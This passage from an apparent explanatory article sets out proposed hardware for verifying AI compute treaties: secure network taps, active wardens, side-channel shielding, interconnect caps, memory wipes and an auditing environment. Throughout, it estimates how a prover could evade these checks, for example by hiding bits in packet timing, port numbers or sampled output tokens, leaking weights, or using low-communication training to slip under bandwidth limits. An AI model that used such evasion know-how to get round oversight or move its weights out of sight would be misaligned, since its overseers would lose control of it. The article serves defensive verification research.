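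A device could still leak a little information through deliberate faults. If it sends a wrong answer, the mismatch gives an accomplice one bit of information, a single yes or no. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

### Cleaning the light

Even when the bits match, the beam could carry a second message. The verifier's device might vary the wavelength or polarisation of its light, or delay some packets slightly, in ways that the prover's receiver would miss. In his *Part III* article, Cankaya cites a calculation that packet timing alone could carry up to 81,913 bits per second on a one-gigabit-per-second link. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in three thousandths of a second, although a one-terabyte model would take about three years.

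The prover therefore places its own gateway on the line. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal, reads the bits, and sends them on with a new laser, in batches or at random times. This process, called optical-electrical-optical conversion, preserves the bits but removes the original timing and any extra modulation in the light.

This assures the prover that only correct hashes go out, but a machine that the prover controls now handles every hash, so the prover might replace the hash of real traffic with the hash of a doctored record. A second splitter, placed after the gateway, returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with what it originally sent and can tell whether the hashes were changed.

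If the verifier's device finds that the gateway has altered a hash, its normal route for reporting this runs through the same gateway, as Cankaya acknowledges. Signatures reduce the problem. If the device signs each hash with a key that the prover doesn't have, the prover can block a hash but can't forge one, and the verifier will notice when the expected hashes stop arriving. The signing method would have to allow only one valid signature per message, or the choice of signature could become another hidden channel. Cankaya still lists a secure alarm channel as an open research question.

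Links that carry messages towards the confidential data, such as the verifier's challenges to the auditing environment, need a data diode, which lets signals travel in only one direction. An optical isolator, which blocks light coming back, can serve as one. To make a return message harder still, the sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover also adds splitters on both sides of the diode to read every challenge that goes in and check that no light comes back. The verifier can confirm that its challenge arrived only when the answer comes out through the separate, cleaned exit.

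### What the arrangement still assumes

A single undeclared cable could bypass the optical parts, so Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, everyone who enters, the devices they touch, and the cabling to the taps and sensors. The verifier would install sensors that monitor the servers for suspicious radio and acoustic signals and can transmit only an alarm. Inspectors would check random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals. A rival could recruit an inspector, so the prover might insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

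This is a large assumption, and it may be the hardest part in practice. Cankaya and colleagues' design requires physical monitoring, but they say they do not try to solve that problem. Seals would help, though Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable. They think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. That is less reassuring for a few dozen taps, because tampering with just one might be enough. It is also unclear how to install the taps securely and supply them with power.

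Each state also needs processors that it can trust without depending on the other. Cankaya's rule is that each party relies only on chips it made and assembled at home, because inspecting a chip made elsewhere is not enough. Suitable hardened programmable chips exist, and some are used in air-defence networks. But he says that securing the supply chain for them takes years and expensive infrastructure, while he aims to install the system within weeks or months. A state without a stock of these chips would have to start securing its supply well before any treaty.

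Finally, the cross-checks depend on the devices not sharing a flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a usable weakness in any given device. Two unrelated devices would both fail one time in 10,000, but two with the same faulty component would fail together one time in 100. Cankaya therefore wants the devices to have as little code in common as possible, in addition to separate supply chains. He also adds a third device for the auditing environment, which belongs to neither side. Research on this kind of diversity is at an early stage. One project he cites, SAFER PATH, was designed to run programs safely across physically different processors that might contain trojans, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their own device in software but have not yet built one.

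## What would network taps record?

A tap records only the traffic on its cable, so the evidence depends on which cables the two sides choose to tap. A large AI site has three main networks. One carries north-south traffic, and the other two carry east-west traffic. Of those two, the storage network connects the accelerators to the disks that hold models and datasets, and the compute network connects the accelerators to one another.

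Operators often give these networks separate cables. Cisco's reference design for a server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators has eight network cards for east-west traffic and two for north-south. Separate cables help the verifier because an inspector can trace a cable to see where it goes. If the networks share a cable, the tap has to sort the traffic using address labels that the prover's own equipment wrote.

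### What each network carries

A customer's question to a chatbot arrives over the north-south network, mixed with other customers' questions, engineers' login sessions and job-scheduling commands. If no accelerator has the right model in memory, the weights arrive over the storage network. The accelerators then pass intermediate results to one another over the compute network, and the answer leaves over the north-south network, usually one token at a time.

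Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compared taps on all three networks. His cost estimates are shares of the price of the whole site:

| Network | What a tap could show | Practical coverage | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-south, at the building's edge | Prompts, replies, training scripts, logins, files in and out | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage | Datasets and models that the machines load, and copies of the weights that they save during training | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.75% |
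| Compute | The numbers that accelerators exchange while training or running a model | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

In principle, a complete record at the edge would be enough to detect a secret job, because whoever runs it has to send instructions in and get results out, creating traffic that the declared work wouldn't produce. But a prover might hide its messages inside permitted traffic, so Cankaya treats the inner taps as further layers of defence. A storage tap would show that the machines had loaded an undeclared model, but not that they were doing undeclared work with a declared one. A compute tap gives direct evidence of large training runs, in which thousands of accelerators must repeatedly combine their gradients, the corrections each has calculated for the model's weights.

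Inner taps also have gaps, because machines can exchange data over local links that bypass the tapped cable. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips in a single group called a pod. If only the cables between pods were tapped, an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending data over a tapped cable.

In Cankaya's system overview, the two sides negotiate how many machines to put behind each edge tap. For inference, a few hundred accelerators can form a group whose heaviest traffic stays inside the group. A training run needs either a boundary around many more machines, possibly the whole cluster, or taps on the inner networks as well.

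### Passive and active taps

A passive tap is an optical splitter on a working cable. It adds no delay and can't alter the data, but it diverts some of the light. Precision Optical Technologies' *Test Access Point Datasheet 5.0* (2023) lists a splitter that nominally sends 90% of the light onwards and 10% to the monitor. After losses of 0.8 decibels on the cable path and 12 decibels on the monitor path, about 83% of the light continues along the cable and 6% reaches the monitor.

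Whether the link still works depends on how much more light it was receiving than it needed. Cankaya calculates that single-mode fibre, which has a narrow core and usually serves the longer links, can tolerate such a splitter. Multimode fibre, a cheaper type common on short links, generally can't with standard cabling. Even where the fibre can tolerate the splitter, he expects the link to be less reliable. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links already run on much weaker signals than others, so losing half a decibel on every link would cause some of the weakest to fail. A brief fault on one link can disrupt an entire training run.

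With an active tap, the cable ends at the device, which reads the data and transmits a fresh copy. The device can therefore change the timing of the traffic and rewrite parts of it to remove hidden messages. Engineers call a device that does this an active warden. An active tap adds delay, and if it breaks, the link goes down. A unit of 256 accelerators that sold 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million would lose $100,000 in revenue for each day its tap was down, so the taps would need backups.

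Cankaya would use active taps at the edge, where a few extra milliseconds hardly matter because a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. He prefers passive taps on the inner networks, where accelerators constantly wait for one another's results.

Neither type suits the copper cables that connect machines inside a rack. A splitter works only on light, so a copper tap has to read the electrical signal. At the newest speeds, as little as a thirty-thousandth of the signal's power may reach the receiving end. One solution is a modified switch chip that copies some of the traffic passing through it, but only the switch's manufacturer could make it. The other is to put a retimer, a chip that cleans up and retransmits the signal, in the middle of the cable. Current retimers add a delay of about 60 nanoseconds per pass, and their makers would have to add an output for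 the copy. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

Optical taps don't record traffic over copper links, and this gap is likely to grow. Nvidia already connects 72 accelerators with copper in one rack and plans a much larger version, the NVL576. Cankaya thinks a single NVL576 rack could carry out the main training of a model that counted as frontier in April 2026. Optical taps would record none of the traffic between that rack's chips, so the evidence would have to come from the edge and storage taps.

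### Traffic and cost at the edge

The edge is cheap to monitor because text uses very little bandwidth. Cankaya's worked example is a unit of 32 servers with eight accelerators each, 256 in all. He uses the speed reported by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, about 14,800 output tokens a second from each server generating replies. If 26 of the 32 servers generate replies and the other six process prompts, the unit produces about 385,000 tokens a second.

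Most of the traffic is packaging. When a service streams a reply one token at a time, each token travels in a wrapper that names the model, the request and so on. In Cankaya's example, the wrapped word "Hello" takes up 228 characters. He rounds this up to 250 bytes:

385,000 tokens × 250 bytes = 96 million bytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits a second.

A site with 200,000 accelerators has about 780 units of roughly 256 accelerators each, which together send out roughly 600 gigabits a second. Each unit therefore sends out about 0.8 gigabits a second, which an ordinary 10-gigabit network card could handle with more than 90% of its capacity to spare.

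Real sites also move files, software and diagnostic data, so Cankaya multiplies the total by 100 to see whether the taps would still be affordable. He estimates that processing 60,000 gigabits a second would take about 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, at $5,000 each. It would also take about 300 transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each, bringing the total to $885,000. Elon Musk's company xAI has a site of about that size, Colossus 1, which cost around $9.3 billion according to the research group Epoch AI, so the parts would add about 0.01%.

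This covers only parts, not guards, inspections or secure installation, which may well cost more than the chips. The factor of 100 is also a guess, because Cankaya had no data on what crosses the edge of an AI data centre. But the taps would remain affordable even if the estimate were wrong by another factor of ten.

### Traffic and cost inside the building

Storage traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's published figures show a peak of about 40 gigabytes a second and an average of about 3, so several units could share a bank of hashing chips if the prover avoided saturating all its storage links at once. Cankaya prices a 256-accelerator unit at about $12 million. Hashing its storage traffic would require $15,000 to $30,000 of FPGAs and $20,000 to $30,000 of optical receivers, or 0.3% to 0.5% of that price. An appendix gives 0.6% to 0.75%. That is closer to the total if the operator must also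 spend $40,000 on transceivers for fibre that a splitter can tap.

The compute network carries far too much data to store in full. The links that join one unit to the others can carry 204,800 gigabits a second, more than 250,000 times the unit's traffic at the edge. Cankaya would put a splitter on each of the 256 fibres and send the copies to an optical switch. The switch would connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder, so the prover couldn't predict which transfer the recorder would capture. Keeping 0.01% of the traffic would mean handling about 20 gigabits a second, which one FPGA can do. The parts would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price. Tapping links deeper inside the unit can raise the cost to 1.5%, largely because the operator may have to replace more transceivers.

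Even such a sparse sample is informative, because a single captured block of gradients reflects a whole batch of training data, and a block of the numbers a model stores about a conversation can identify tens of thousands of tokens. To make the samples usable, the prover would label each transfer with its job, its place in the model and its training step. The auditor would then repeat that part of the computation and compare the result with the sample.

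A hash may not work for this comparison, because a replay that differs in one digit gives a completely different hash. Cankaya's simpler solution is to have these taps store the sampled numbers themselves. But the taps would then hold confidential data, unlike the edge taps, and the prover would have to guard against theft.

The supply of optical switches is another obstacle. Epoch AI expects the world to have AI chips equivalent to about 100 million Nvidia H100s by 2027. A global treaty would need roughly 390,000 switches at one per 256 H100 equivalents, but manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya suggests starting with the edge taps, adding storage taps within a year, and installing compute taps over several years, or faster in an emergency.

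### A packet's route through the gateway

The Secure Gateway Device (Cankaya et al., ICML 2026) is an active tap for the edge. It sits just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic, so it can hash readable data. If the site also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version and the prover keeps the keys so the auditing environment can decrypt the records later. This would not work if the keys existed only inside a trusted execution environment, which hides them even from the operator.

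Networks divide data into packets. Each packet has a payload, which holds the content, and headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information. A packet carrying part of a reply out of the building would go through these steps:

1. Before the packet arrives, the prover's and verifier's devices have already used the coin-flip protocol to generate a queue of random numbers that neither side could steer.
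2. The active warden overwrites every header field that the sender could have chosen freely. It sets unused padding to zero and fills fields that need to be unpredictable with the next numbers from the queue. Each side watches the output through a splitter and checks that the warden used the right numbers.
3. The warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between packets no longer carry a message.
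4. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the payload together with those of neighbouring packets.
5. The hash leaves on a separate fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy to compare with its own calculation, and the cleaned signal goes on to the verifier.

Headers need cleaning because even a routine technical field can carry a hidden message. When a customer's computer opens a connection, it picks a port number for receiving the reply. An accomplice outside could pick port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1. At 1,000 connections a second, this would send in more than 10 megabytes a day, which is plenty for secret instructions. A machine inside the building that opens a connection typically has about 28,000 ports to choose from, so its choice can encode nearly 15 bits each time.

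If the warden removed this freedom by giving every connection a predictable number, outsiders could forge packets and hijack connections. If it uses random numbers instead, it must keep a table of each connection's original and replacement numbers so that replies reach the right program. For TCP, the internet's main transmission protocol, it must also adjust a counter in every packet in both directions. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

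The device hashes only the payloads. Operators rarely keep headers for long, and a prover that lost even one random number from a header could not reproduce a hash that included it. Excluding headers also keeps the warden's changes to them from affecting the hash. The warden does not change the wording of the replies, which could still carry a hidden message.

A prover would also worry that a verifier's device on its main cable might alter the traffic as well as record it, perhaps to sabotage a training run. Cankaya proposes that the prover install passive taps before and after the device and compare the two copies.

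### What the prover has to keep

Each hash is useful only as long as the prover can produce the data behind it. Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much storage this would take for a site with 100,000 Nvidia accelerators, assuming that each produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token travels in 200 bytes:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year.

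A petabyte is a million gigabytes. A 28-terabyte disk cost about €500 in early 2026. The prover would need 45,000 of these disks a year, which would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a site.

The estimate is meant as an upper bound. It assumes that every accelerator generates replies at full speed all year and that nothing is compressed. Nearly all the stored data would be the wrappers around the tokens. If the prover stored each token as a four-byte number and could rebuild the wrappers exactly, a year of replies would fit into about 25 petabytes.

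On the other hand, the figure covers only one copy of the data and excludes spare disks, servers and electricity. It also leaves out prompts as negligible, which seems optimistic. If prompts contained 20 times as many tokens as replies, at about four characters a token, they would add about 80 bytes to every 200 already counted, raising the total by 40%.

The bigger uncertainty is what real sites send out besides chatbot replies. Measuring this matters much more for the storage budget than for the taps, which stay cheap even if a site sends out 100 times as much data as its chatbot replies account for. Storing all of that data would cost this site about €2.25 billion a year in disks, though the prover would avoid most of the expense if the extra traffic consisted of files it keeps anyway or data it can regenerate exactly.

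### Guessing a record from its hash

The verifier also needs storage, and the amount depends on how many packets each hash covers. If each token has its own packet and each packet its own 32-byte hash, the site above produces about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Using one hash for every 100 packets reduces this to 2 petabytes.

Grouping also protects confidentiality against dictionary attacks, in which a verifier hashes every plausible record in advance and looks for a match. Language models typically have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities in an instant and read every reply that left the building.

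Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a record must be to prevent this. They assume the attacker has a chip as fast as the best Bitcoin-mining hardware, which computes 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10^20 in a month. In that month it could try every sequence of three tokens and about a third of the sequences of four, so they recommend at least five. But real text is far from random, and if only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow any given one, the chip could try every plausible sequence of six in a month and about half of those of seven. They therefore raise the recommendation to ten, because the chip would need about 160 million years to try every plausible sequence of that length.

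Ten tokens may still be too few, because this calculation treats all 1,000 candidates as equally likely. An attacker with a good language model would try the most likely wording first. Suppose the attacker has some idea of the topic, and the model gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance each time. The attacker would need at most about a million guesses (4^10) to find a ten-token record. A hash that covers 100 such tokens would take up to 4^100 guesses, far more than any computer could make. Hashing 100 packets together, which the authors also suggest, looks much safer than relying on ten tokens. Unpredictable details in the wrapper, such as the exact time of the reply, would also protect the records, but a future standard format might omit such details.

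Larger groups of packets make checking slower. At the extreme, a single hash for a month of traffic would need almost no storage, but the auditor would have to repeat a month of work to check it. Groups will also split conversations. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, with one token in each, and the site sends a reply of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. To answer a challenge to the first hash, the prover has to produce both conversations and know exactly where the second reply was split.

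The prover therefore keeps an index, which Cankaya calls a manifest. A public version might show the verifier only that one run of hashes belongs to a chatbot reply and the next to a file download, so that the verifier can choose which kind of record to challenge. The entries are only the prover's claims, so the auditing environment checks them against the data. The two sides would still have to agree on a fixed group size, and Cankaya lists the best size as an open question.

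### Precedents and prototypes

Most of the parts for these taps exist, and some already operate where people have a motive to cheat. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 FPGA-based devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store trading traffic, because European market rules require records that would stand up in a legal dispute. About 100 American telecommunications providers use a passive probe for court-ordered wiretaps. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA network card approved for NATO traffic classified as secret. It configures the chip in a secure facility after manufacture, so that no one at the factory can know which circuit to sabotage.

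These precedents show that taps can keep up with fast links and produce reliable evidence, but not that a tap can serve two hostile owners. A stock exchange trusts its own taps and can read everything they record, whereas a treaty tap must satisfy a verifier who isn't allowed to see the data and a prover who suspects the device. Earlier active wardens don't solve this problem either. Researchers at Rice University built the most advanced one that Cankaya knows of from a programmable network switch, and they assumed that one party trusts the device.

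Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is doing much of the practical work on network taps. It has compared how tap technologies affect signal strength, reliability and delay, and is investigating whether passive splitters work under realistic conditions on links that carry 53 to 112 billion signal pulses a second. The result will largely determine whether storage and compute taps can be deployed quickly and cheaply. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is also building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a separate test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures.

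The work is at an early stage. *Fides*, an open-source program that simulates a packet-hashing tap, summarises a status report in which Amodo graded 17 strands of engineering and found only four active. Work on new types of tap had not started, and work on wardens to counter hidden channels was not on track.

Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require an active warden built into the circuits of an FPGA, because a reprogrammable switch is too exposed to tampering, but nobody has built one yet. In simulation, Cankaya and colleagues' gateway handled 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They expect dedicated hardware to reach that speed, since other teams have built wardens that run that fast. A first demonstration would need only one AI server, one FPGA gateway and one server to check the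 records, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could develop it in a few months.

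## What could the taps miss?

Even with a tap on every cable, a prover might evade the audit at a declared site in two ways. It might get information out, either in a form the auditor can't recognise or by a route other than the cables. It might also have its machines do work that sends nothing over a tapped cable, though secret work is of little use to a prover that can't retrieve the results.

Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit from leaking is probably futile, so they estimate the most that each remaining channel could carry and look for ways to reduce that amount.

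### Hidden information in ordinary replies

The largest channel is the model's output text. A model usually chooses each token partly at random from several candidates. An auditor who knows the random numbers can repeat the choice, but rounding can vary slightly between runs, which sometimes changes a close choice. If the auditor tolerates such differences, the prover has a little freedom to choose what the replies contain.

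Cankaya and colleagues put this freedom at about 0.1 bit per token, based on an experiment by Rinberg and colleagues with an open model. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a completely free choice of token could carry about 17 bits. Checking the replies cut this to less than 0.5% of the maximum. For a site with 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total is:

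200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bit = 40 million bits a second.

At 40 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model could leave the site in under three days. This worst case assumes that every accelerator generates text at full speed and the prover controls all the replies. But even a tenth of that capacity could move the model in just over three weeks.

Apparent malfunctions could carry far less information. If a reply breaks off halfway, an outsider can't tell whether the hardware really failed. Meta's experience training its Llama 3 models suggests one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours, or about 96 a day at this site. Each could carry at most about 13 bits, or roughly 1 kilobit a day in total, enough for a short sentence. Auditors can look for suspicious failure rates, and the gateway could add random failures of its own to obscure any message.

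Packet timing could still carry hidden data after the gateway re-times the traffic. The number of packets in each 10-millisecond window could carry up to 19 bits on a 100-gigabit link, or about 2 kilobits a second, and the order of the packets could carry much more. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose that the gateway send a fixed number of packets per connection in a fixed order. Only the opening and closing of connections could then carry hidden data, and they don't estimate how much.

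Model outputs could carry the most information because the site produces 400 million tokens a second, and each one adds a fraction of a bit. Over a day, they could carry almost three billion times as much as the failures. Exact replay would remove the cause of the problem, because an auditor who could reproduce every digit of the original calculation would have no reason to tolerate differences and would count any unexpected token as a mismatch. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest adding just enough noise to the model's scores to mask the rounding differences. They estimate that this would add only microseconds per token, but the method is still only an idea.

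The gateway does not limit hidden messages in incoming traffic, because users can write whatever they like in their prompts. A prover could therefore easily send in secret instructions, so the audit has to catch the resulting work or its output.

### Leaks around the cables

Information could also leave a building as radio waves or sound, or through power lines and cooling pipes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes and proposes defences. It is based on three weeks of desk research, and nobody has yet built a prototype of the whole system.

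The defences rely on a basic result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

maximum bits per second = range of frequencies × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power).

A verifier can reduce the signal with enclosures and filters, and increase the noise with jammers. To limit transmission over a 1-gigahertz-wide band to 1 kilobit a second, it has to keep the signal below about 0.7 millionths of the noise power, which is 62 decibels below the noise (every 10 decibels is a factor of ten).

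Some enclosures built to an American intelligence standard already weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. AI racks are harder to enclose this well because they need large openings for air, power and optical fibre. MIRI would accept a cheaper sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks. Air and cables would pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and a jammer inside would emit noise that the prover can't predict.

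Jamming could also blind the verifier's own sensors. To prevent this, the sensor could use a copy of the jamming signal to subtract it from what it receives. Researchers have done this with ordinary radios, cancelling 39 decibels of the jamming. Alternatively, the jammer can pause while the sensor listens, briefly enough that the prover has no time to react.

Leaks through power cables are harder to block. A filter has to let the mains current through, and commercial filters typically let other low frequencies through with it. If the signal were as strong as the noise, an unfiltered band 10 kilohertz wide could carry 10 kilobits a second on each cable, or 640 kilobits a second across a group of racks with 64 power cables. Filters alone would therefore not meet MIRI's target of keeping leaks to a few kilobits a second. MIRI expects that jamming would reduce the leak to tens of bits a second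 on each cable.

MIRI suggests letting the cooling water fall through open air in a transparent tank, which interrupts sound travelling along the pipes and would expose a hidden cable. Inspectors would also search for transmitters that don't belong in a server, and take a few machines apart.

The parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and dismantling ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

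At 5 kilobits a second, a fairly small model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to leak. But a large site with 200,000 accelerators, at 72 to a rack, has about 350 groups of racks. If each group leaked 1 kilobit a second, together they could leak a one-terabyte model in about nine months. That combined rate is less than a hundredth of the estimated capacity of the model outputs, so better replay would do more for security than better enclosures.

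### Work that stays inside

A limit that protects model weights may be too loose for other purposes. One kilobit a second is about 11 megabytes a day, enough for more than two million tokens of plain text. A state that secretly used an approved model to write propaganda would not need more than that. The verifier therefore also needs ways to limit the secret work itself, and the main proposals are at very different stages:

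| Check | What it could do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits between machines | Block or reveal ordinary large-scale training | Tested on four accelerators, using software that a prover could falsify |
| Memory wipes | Remove hidden models and partial results | Demonstrated on a Raspberry Pi, with speed tests on H200 hardware |
| Timed memory challenges | Show that certain data are in a particular machine | Not yet demonstrated between servers |
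| Resource accounting | Show whether the declared work explains the machines' time | On paper, with related research awaiting publication |
| Sampling of internal traffic | Give direct evidence of training | On paper, with some parts under test |
| Power sensors | Show whether machines were busy | Sensors exist, but a state could probably disguise its workload |

### Limiting traffic between machines

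Only training requires copies of a model to keep exchanging gradients. A verifier could therefore cap traffic between groups of machines at a level that allows inference but makes ordinary training impractically slow.

Training requires far more network traffic than generating replies. The model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, and a full set of gradients for it is about 1.3 terabytes. If copies of the model exchange gradients every 10 seconds, each must send about 134 gigabytes a second. A unit of 72 accelerators that generates replies needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second, roughly a hundred-thousandth as much.

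Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea in a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher. They used software to measure the traffic between two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators. Traffic averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second when they trained two small language models. Among the inference jobs, text generation produced about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second, which all the inference jobs stayed below once the models had loaded.

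Loading a model breaks the limit because the weights have to reach the accelerators before the model can run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check that the model is approved before letting the weights through at full speed.

They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a published training method that needs much less communication. Each server trained alone for 500 steps before the two combined their results. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor easily detected.

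A hard cap would slow this method much less than it slows ordinary training. At 1 megabyte a second, 10 terabytes would take almost four months to send, while 100 gigabytes would take little more than a day. The cap is more effective on larger models, since a single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take about 15 days. But existing compression methods can shrink gradients about a hundredfold, cutting that to under four hours.

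The experiment shows that ordinary training and inference look very different on a network, but it doesn't show that the check is secure. The software ran on the prover's own machines, where an average developer could falsify its readings, and it sampled the traffic only every 15 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of the weights. Both may need much less communication. With a cap, the verifier also can't distinguish one approved use of a model from another, but never needs to see what the machines are sending. Amodo Design has separately prototyped a limiter that runs on programmable network hardware.

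The cap applies only between groups, so it does not prevent training within one. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* therefore proposes limiting each group to the machines, memory, storage and outside bandwidth it needs to run models up to an agreed size with reasonable efficiency.

### Questioning and wiping the memory

A model being trained in secret must be stored somewhere, and the verifier can test what a machine's memory holds. In what Cankaya calls a memory challenge, a device that the verifier controls requests a randomly chosen piece of the data that should be there and times the response. Reading the data from the machine's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds. Fetching it from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds longer, so a late response suggests that the data was stored elsewhere.

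On a well-tuned connection, the timing should vary by no more than a few hundred nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable. But Cankaya knows of no experiment that has distinguished one server's memory from another's over a data-centre network. Most earlier experiments placed the timing device next to the memory, which would be expensive to do across a whole site.

The same kind of question can show that a machine is storing nothing else. If the verifier knows how much memory there is, it can have the prover fill all of it with random-looking data that can't be compressed. Any hidden model has to be overwritten to make room. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a first test, which works as follows:

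1. The verifier sends the machine a random starting number.
2. The machine uses it to compute a huge set of values, each of which is a hash that depends on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and compares them with its own calculations.
4. The machine has to answer before a deadline that is too short for it to recompute a missing value.

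The processor that Amodo tested could compute about 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond deadline. Amodo arranged the values so that recomputing a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes, but a processor about 60% faster could do that in time. A shorter deadline would widen this margin and seems achievable, because data-centre networks respond within microseconds.

On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the method overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of main memory and all of an attached disk. Amodo then measured the method's speed on a server with H200 accelerators. From those results, Amodo estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks and about 24 hours with them. A one-terabyte drive took about 95 minutes to fill, and the disk estimate scales that time up to the tray's 15 terabytes. Writing to several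 drives in parallel might shorten the wipe, as might keeping the disks outside the monitored group.

A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of the machines' working time. The prover would have to wipe all connected machines at once, because otherwise it could move hidden data from one to another. The wipe also has to leave some memory for the operating system and drivers. Amodo aims to reduce this to less than a gigabyte, which might still hold a very small model.

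### Accounting for time and power

Resource accounting is a more detailed version of the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart described. The auditor would replay a sample of jobs to estimate how many accelerator-hours the declared work needed. Cankaya proposes making this estimate more precise by simulating how much memory, bandwidth and arithmetic each job used.

Any hours left over may have an innocent explanation, since customers ask fewer questions at night and software rarely keeps every chip fully busy. A power meter that the verifier controls would help, because idle accelerators draw much less power than busy ones. If the machines drew full power all night, the prover could not claim that they had been idle.

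Power readings are less reliable for identifying the type of work. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used readings of power, memory use, chip speed and temperature to classify jobs as training or inference. But Scher and Thiergart's doubts about power monitoring apply here too, because a state could run extra calculations to smooth out the pattern.

Random samples of the internal traffic would be harder to explain away, but nobody has shown that Cankaya's sampling scheme works at full speed.

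### Training across several sites

If a prover openly trains a model at two sites, the gradients pass through the taps at the edge of both. The auditor can't explain what one site sent without knowing what that site received from the other, so the auditor has to check their records together. The amount of data could also be a problem. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, exchanging uncompressed gradients after every 10-second training step would produce about 11.6 petabytes of outgoing traffic a day at each site. That is more than three times the maximum that Cankaya and colleagues estimated for chatbot traffic at a site with 100,000 accelerators. Exchanging them once every 500 steps would reduce the traffic to about 23 terabytes a day.

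Secret training across sites is the harder case, particularly if it uses reinforcement learning, because most of the computing can then pass as inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a state that generates the model's attempts at tasks at declared sites and updates the weights at hidden ones with 5% of its computing power. The essay concludes that limits on communication might barely slow such training, given the weaknesses of current prototypes. It argues that any one of three stricter measures would probably make the training impractical with today's algorithms:

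- **Resource accounting that explains more than 95% of the computing.** No published demonstration has achieved this.
- **Memory wipes every few minutes.** New weights would have to reach the declared site through the bandwidth limit, and a wipe would delete them before they had finished arriving. Amodo's estimate of 43 minutes for a single wipe is far too slow for this.
- **Replay that leaves less than 0.01% of the output capacity for hidden data.** The figure behind Cankaya and colleagues' estimate is just under 0.5%, up to about 50 times too high.

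The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that get around any of these measures, unless AI were already greatly speeding up the research. In a later note, the author was more optimistic about building the measures at short notice and expected prototypes of some within months.

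## What happens inside the auditing environment?

The auditing environment holds the most sensitive equipment in Cankaya's design. There, the verifier relies on programmable computers that handle the prover's readable data, including model weights, so even a leak of a few bits could matter. The environment is small, perhaps only three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

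The environment contains at least three computer clusters. The prover relies on one, the verifier on another and a third party on the last. Each has its own supply chain, hardware and software, and all of them sit inside a monitored enclosure whose only outside connections are the controlled links.

### One request, from challenge to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot in March to summarise a lease and gets a reply of 300 tokens. The network tap hashes this traffic along with everything else on the cable. In June, the verifier's random selection happens to include the hashes that cover the reply. The check then runs as follows:

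1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes into the environment through a one-way link. At most, the prover's public manifest has told it that they cover a reply to a prompt.
2. The prover loads the recorded traffic, its private manifest entries and the details that the clusters need to repeat the job. These include the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Optical splitters copy everything that comes in, so all three clusters receive the same data.
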